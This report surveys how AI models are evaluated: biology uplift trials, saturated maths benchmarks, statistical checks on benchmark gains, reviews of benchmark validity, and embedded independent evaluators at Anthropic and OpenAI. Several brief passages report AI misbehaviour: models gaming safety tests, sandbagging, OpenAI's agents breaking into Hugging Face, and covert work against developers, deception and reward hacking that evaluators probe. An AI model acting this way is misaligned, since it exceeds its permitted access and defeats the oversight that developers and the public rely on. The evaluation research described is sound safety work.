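The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts score only 21.1% on the questions without images, and Beam, a recent model, is among the best performers.

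The experts' score of 21.1% makes them look worse than they are. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets the mark only by identifying every true one. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 73% of the time would score $0.73^5$, or about 21%. The low score therefore doesn't mean the experts would fail four out of five laboratory problems. As the Beam report acknowledges, the test measures knowledge relevant to biological risks, not the ability to carry out a harmful project from start to finish.

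Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks representing the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters turned off.

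Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't establish that AI helped, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

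*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with many of the same models. Novices worked on difficult written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Only ten people did the written tests, but the effect was large enough to be clear, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

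The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost in the interaction, as in the medical trial. But novices still gained a great deal from the models on written tasks and little in the laboratory. The most natural explanation is that laboratory work requires skills that a written answer can't supply, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

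Beginners in the laboratory also have to notice that something is wrong and describe it themselves, which is one of their main difficulties. A written test removes that difficulty, because the question is already in an expert's words and a beginner can pass it to the model. In the trial, two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Yet the people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap. The models also added to the gap by often giving wrong information on one of the harder tasks. All the explanations therefore apply to some extent, but the trial can't show how much each contributed.

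The trial's result surprised people who had followed the test scores. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Models have improved since the trial, as have tools built for laboratory biology, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

### Gains that a saturated test can't register

In all these comparisons, the test score made the model look more useful than it was. Scores near the maximum can instead understate how useful a model is, because the model can improve a lot while its score hardly changes.

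GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. That rise correctly showed that models were rapidly getting better at mathematics. But a better model could now gain at most 2.4 points, or about one problem. The standard error of such a high score on about 50 problems is roughly 2 points, so a perfect score would be hard to distinguish from Astra's.

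According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, with the help of internal Claude models. It was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

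None of this could appear in the Tier 4 score, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have seen progress stop in September. This is partly because the score has a ceiling and partly because the benchmark can't include open problems, since evaluators need a known answer to mark against.

Epoch AI has tried to extend the scale of difficulty with a benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath* explains that scattered AI solutions to such problems are hard to interpret, because a problem may be unimportant or may have stayed open only because few people had tried it. Mathematicians helped sort the benchmark's problems by significance, according to *About FrontierMath*.

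Software has had similar gains. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI agents, and the AI cost about $120,000. The human-written patches in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines on average. Even a high score on such small repairs can't show whether a model can help rebuild an entire program.

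The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Nobody did the same job without AI for comparison, and METR's trial showed that such estimates can be far off. But the rewrite is real, and even a much smaller time saving would far exceed any in the 2025 trials.

### The limits of results in use

A famous proof or a finished rewrite shows that something is possible, but not how likely the next attempt is to succeed, because failed attempts usually go unreported. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions, for under $2,000 each, to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

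OpenAI's next release, in October, did include the number of problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. It had already withdrawn three proofs by then. Fully solving 6% of a list of major open problems is extraordinary, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend money on a particular problem also needs to know that the model didn't fully solve the other 94%. djbinder's count avoids one kind of selection, because no company chose the list, but it includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it doesn't measure what models do alone.

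Randomised trials count failures too, but most are small. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If the success rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, a trial with 80% power needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people in each group. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the laboratory trial would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there was none.

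Results also arrive late. Bean and colleagues published their findings 16 months after the last participant finished. Four leading models came out during the laboratory trial alone, and its published results did not cover the newest models. Control groups are becoming harder to recruit too, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI.

A laboratory trial doesn't necessarily cost more than creating a benchmark. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But evaluators can run an existing written test on each new model fairly cheaply, while a trial of a new model needs more participants and weeks of their time.

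## Using several kinds of evaluation together

Trials with real users come closest to measuring what a buyer or regulator wants to know, but they are too slow to repeat for every new model, so most decisions have to rest on a mixture of evidence. A single metric always leaves out information, but this matters only if the missing information would have changed someone's decision. The conclusion that no single metric is enough, which researchers often draw, is therefore too strong as a general rule.

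### When one score is enough

Suppose a company gets 10,000 emails a month and wants a model to sort them into five folders. Staff have already sorted a random sample of 2,000 recent emails, which no developer has seen, and a misfiled email wastes about a minute of someone's time. Two models cost the same, but one sorts 96% of the sample correctly and the other 93%. The first would save about five more hours a month than the second. Knowing which emails each model got wrong wouldn't change the choice. Accuracy is enough here because the test emails come from the job, every mistake wastes about the same amount of time, and nobody has trained a model for the test.

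Suppose a clinic wants a model to read patients' messages and decide which are urgent. It tries two models on 1,000 old messages, 100 of them about emergencies.

| | Right | Needless urgent visits | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Model Y | 870 | 126 | 4 |

Model X is more accurate, but Model Y does less harm if missing an emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless visit. Most doctors would say it is far worse than that. The clinic could still compare the models by a single number, such as total harm, once it had decided how bad each mistake is. Accuracy misleads because it counts all mistakes equally, whatever the decision.

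Decision theory also puts a value on further evidence. Write $S$ for the score someone already has, $E$ for the extra evidence and $U(a)$ for how well action $a$ turns out. The evidence is worth

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid S, E]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid S],$$

which is zero if the same action would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. Say the clinic thinks there is a 70% chance that its chosen model will help patients in practice. A helpful model is worth 100 units, a harmful one loses 150, and doing nothing is worth 0. Adopting the model now has an expected value of $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 150 = 25$. If a trial could reveal the truth, the clinic would adopt the model only if it helped, for an expected value of 70, so the trial is worth up to 45 units. If the clinic were already 95% sure, the same trial would be worth only 7.5.

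### What each method can detect

HELM, the Stanford collection of language-model tests, was an early attempt to measure more than accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, combined 16 core uses, such as answering questions and summarising news, with seven measures: accuracy, calibration, robustness to changes in the input, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations for 30 models. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core uses, so many models had hardly any tests in common.

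Some of the extra measures added little, because models that were more accurate also tended to be more robust and fairer. Calibration added more, because on some tasks the more accurate models were worse calibrated, which accuracy scores alone could not have shown. An extra measure is most useful when it can rank models differently from the measures an evaluator already has.

Almost all of HELM's results came from fixed prompts and automatic marking, so they shared the weaknesses of that method, while other methods have different weaknesses.

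| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Gaps in knowledge, large differences between models | Whether the model can do the work, and whether users can get the answer out of it | Lowest, once the questions exist |
| Executed tasks | Whether code runs or an action has the right result | Faults that the automatic check doesn't cover, and cheating that passes it | Low to moderate |
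| Expert marking | Poor quality in open-ended work | Rare faults, because experts can read only a small sample | High |
| Adversarial testing | Failures that ordinary use would seldom trigger | How often those failures happen, and any that the attackers didn't find | Moderate to high |
| Trials with human users | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Rare harms, and anything about newer models | Highest |
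| Monitoring after release | Rare failures and unexpected uses | Harm before release, errors nobody notices, and what would have happened without the model | Moderate, but continuing |

How much a second method helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose each of two checks has a 20% chance of passing a bad model, and write $q$ for that chance and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two mistakes. The chance that both checks pass the bad model is

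$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

If two evaluations are each wrong 20% of the time, they are both wrong 4% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 12% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. Mistakes are probably strongly correlated between two public multiple-choice tests, and less correlated between a multiple-choice test and a review by experts.

### A five-point gain on GPQA Diamond

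A developer announces that its new model scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, up from 80% for the old one. On 198 questions, that is a lead of ten. A company that makes industrial coatings uses the old model to answer its chemists' questions and wants to know whether to switch. (The results in this example are invented.)

The company should first run both models in the same harness, with the same prompt, temperature, tools and token limit. Changing the prompt and temperature alone can move a score by about as much as this lead, so if the lead disappears, it probably came from the set-up. If the new model leads only when it can write three times as much, the gain is real, but the company will pay for the extra text on every question.

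Then the company should compare the models question by question. If the new model leads by ten, it may have correctly answered 12 questions that the old one missed and missed 2 that the old one got right, or the split may be 26 to 16. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 26 to 16 would occur about one time in six. With the 26–16 split, the company doesn't yet have good reason to think the new model is better, and it knows that switching would mean wrong answers to 16 questions that the old model got right.

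Reading the transcripts for those 14 or 42 questions takes a day or two. The old model may have found the right answer and then run out of tokens, or put the answer where the marking program didn't look. Gains on such questions don't show that the new model is better at science. If the new model states an answer with no working, or remarks that it has seen the question before, contamination becomes more likely. The best evidence of real improvement, though not conclusive, is a transcript in which the new model works through a problem and avoids a mistake the old one made.

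Next, the company could withhold the options and mark the answers by answer matching. Only 126 of the 198 questions make sense without options, so it should compare the models on those 126 questions both with and without them. If the new model has a large lead with options and none without them, it has probably become better at using the options. But this check is weak because the sample is small. If the models differ on 15% of the items, the standard error of the lead on 126 questions is $\sqrt{0.15/126}$, or about 3.5 points, so a lead that shrinks from 5 points to 2 would not show whether the new model had become better at using the options.

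Fresh questions from specialists are a better check, provided both models answer them. Suppose the old model falls from 80% to 74% on the new set and the new model falls from 85% to 79%. The new questions are simply harder, and the lead has survived. If the new model also falls to 74%, its lead was specific to the published questions, most likely because they or close copies of them were in its training data. A reliable answer is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point lead at the usual 5% significance level, again with the models differing on 15% of items, the company would need

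$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 470$$

new questions. That is more than GPQA's full set of 448, and a coatings company is unlikely to pay for them. A consortium or a government institute might. To catch narrow training, some of the questions should take another form, such as finding the error in an experimental plan.

The last check uses the chemists' own work. For a month, the company could randomly assign each of their questions to one of the two models and have a senior chemist judge whether the answer is good enough to act on, without knowing which model gave it. If the new model passed all the other checks but does no better on this one, the chemists probably don't need its extra knowledge of science. They may be leaving out details that the model needs. The company should still switch if the chemists get clearly better answers from the new model, for example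 because it asks for missing details, even if its lead on GPQA Diamond turns out to be luck.

If the two models cost the same and switching back is easy, the company can skip most of this and try the new one. A safety team can't do that, and it would also interpret some results differently. A gain that appears only in an elaborate harness may be worthless to the coatings company, but it matters to a team testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because an attacker could build that harness too.

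### Reviews, audit trails and official guidance

Few buyers can run all these checks, so most depend on what benchmark makers and developers disclose. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers justify their tests in *Measuring what Matters*. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

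Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of them, the items came only from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in such an exam will have been chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles harder numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, even counting papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want.

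The review makes eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to test, keep other skills such as formatting from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task and be open about the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the errors that models make and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. GSM8K meets only some of the checklist items. Its makers wrote new problems, described the skills involved and reported results over several runs, but they kept back no questions for later use and didn't analyse the models' errors. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but a less clear test of logical reasoning.

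A single expert reviewed most of the papers, and on the 46 that two experts reviewed, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review covers only papers at academic conferences, which leaves out many tests that companies build and publish themselves. It also didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the checklist predict results in use better than others do, which seems likely but should be checked.

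In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a simpler rule, that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Each published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, any requirements the tests assume but the tasks don't mention, the checks for leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would publish a second score for that part.

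SWE-bench Verified shows why the second score matters. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of its 500 tasks but, as Ganhotra points out, didn't publish its verdict on each task. The best model at the time had solved 80.9% of the 500, or about 404 tasks. Its score on the other 418 tasks would be about 97% if it had solved none of the faulty ones, and 77% if it had solved all 82. Nobody outside OpenAI can say where in that range its true score is.

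The rule would also apply to companies' private benchmarks, which now appear in launch announcements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had checked the tasks. An audit trail would cost much less than a field trial, and most of the information already exists. It wouldn't correct a bad score, though, and even if it showed no problems with a coding test, we still wouldn't know whether maintainers would accept the code.

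Official guidance includes some of the same measures. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it calls for evaluations suited to each serious risk. It lists question sets, task-based tests, adversarial testing and trials of how much a model helps people as possible methods, but leaves the choice to developers. The evaluations should be rigorous and reproducible, with tools good enough to reveal what the model can do even if it is underperforming on purpose. Developers should also monitor models after release and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

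In January 2026, NIST issued a voluntary draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark, to record the settings, to report uncertainty and to claim no more than the results support. The guide covers only automated benchmarks, the first two rows of the table of methods. NIST's broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), also voluntary, also calls for monitoring systems in use and having them assessed by people who didn't build them.

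### Evaluators inside the companies

Some questions can be answered only with access to a company's records, such as how many versions of a model it tested or what was in the training data. Safety tests have the same problem. Companies publish benchmark results on how well their models behave, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

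Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's own monitoring. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

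Anthropic announced in October that the arrangement had begun with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

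A developer's right to remove material from an outside review does not reliably predict how much it will remove. Anthropic could block publication of an October review or remove anything from it, but it removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that assessment, and said its aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Anthropic probably removed more in November because that assessment covered how it builds its models,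 while the October review covered a document it had already written.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers' intentions. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking capture those behaviours, which makes this an outside study of the tests' construct validity. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

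The limits on publication cover more than trade secrets. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI isn't allowed to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but it means the public learns of problems later. Both assessors may explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings in full.

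Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

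There is also no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same document, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to avoid offending that developer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and equipment.

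Inside access improves the evaluator's evidence much more than everyone else's. Readers of METR's November report have to trust METR's judgement on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Cotra worries that safety standards can't develop on that basis, because other researchers can't examine and dispute the reasoning.

### The case against more measures

A developer can train for several public tests at once, so adding another of the same kind may only give it one more target. The remedy is to hold some tests back, since a developer can't train for a test it hasn't seen. Good results are also harder to fake on an expert review and a user trial than on another set of multiple-choice questions. However, held-back tests lose their value with repeated use, and replacing them costs money.

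Using more measures also gives developers more freedom to choose flattering results. If a new model is no better than the old one, and a developer runs six independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. Using a significance level of about 0.8% for each test would bring that chance back to 5%. A better safeguard is for the developer to name one main measure, the harness and the smallest gain that matters before running any tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on a similar idea, in which the developer makes specific claims about safety and the evaluators try to verify or refute them.

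When nobody can settle in advance how to analyse the data, evaluators can at least publish the result of every reasonable choice. METR's November assessment estimated how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Publishing only the lowest or only the highest figure could have given readers very different impressions of the speed-up. METR also used interviews and internal data on computing, staff and AI use before it settled on "around twice", with high uncertainty.

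Using more measures also makes models harder to compare. If one model is at least as good as another on every measure, the ranking doesn't depend on how the measures are weighted. But if two models' results on $k$ measures were independent and each model were equally likely to lead on each, the probability that one of them would lead on all $k$ would be $2^{1-k}$, which is 50% for two measures and about 3% for six. In practice, benchmark scores tend to rise together, so one model leads on every measure more often than that, but mostly when the two models are far apart. For close rivals, someone has to decide which measures matter most, as the clinic did with its missed emergencies. Combining the scores into an index still requires that decision, but makes it harder to see because it is contained in the weights.

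An organisation that lets any failed check block a model will reject some good models. If each of six independent checks wrongly fails a good model 10% of the time, 47% of good models will fail at least one. That rate may be acceptable for models that could help someone make a weapon but too high for models that sort email. When the danger is lower, a failed check can lead to a closer review instead of blocking the model.

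Cost is the most practical objection, since small developers and academic groups can't afford long trials or teams of experts. It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and stop once no further result could change the decision. If a model gets 40% on the coatings company's basic chemistry questions, the company has no reason to run a month-long trial with its chemists.

When evaluation methods with different weaknesses agree, they provide much stronger evidence of a real improvement than any one of them could alone. Disagreement is also useful, as long as the results are kept separate. Suppose a model passes more automatic tests than its predecessor, but maintainers reject just as many of its patches. An average would show only a modest gain, whereas a developer who sees both results can tell that the quality of the code may need work.
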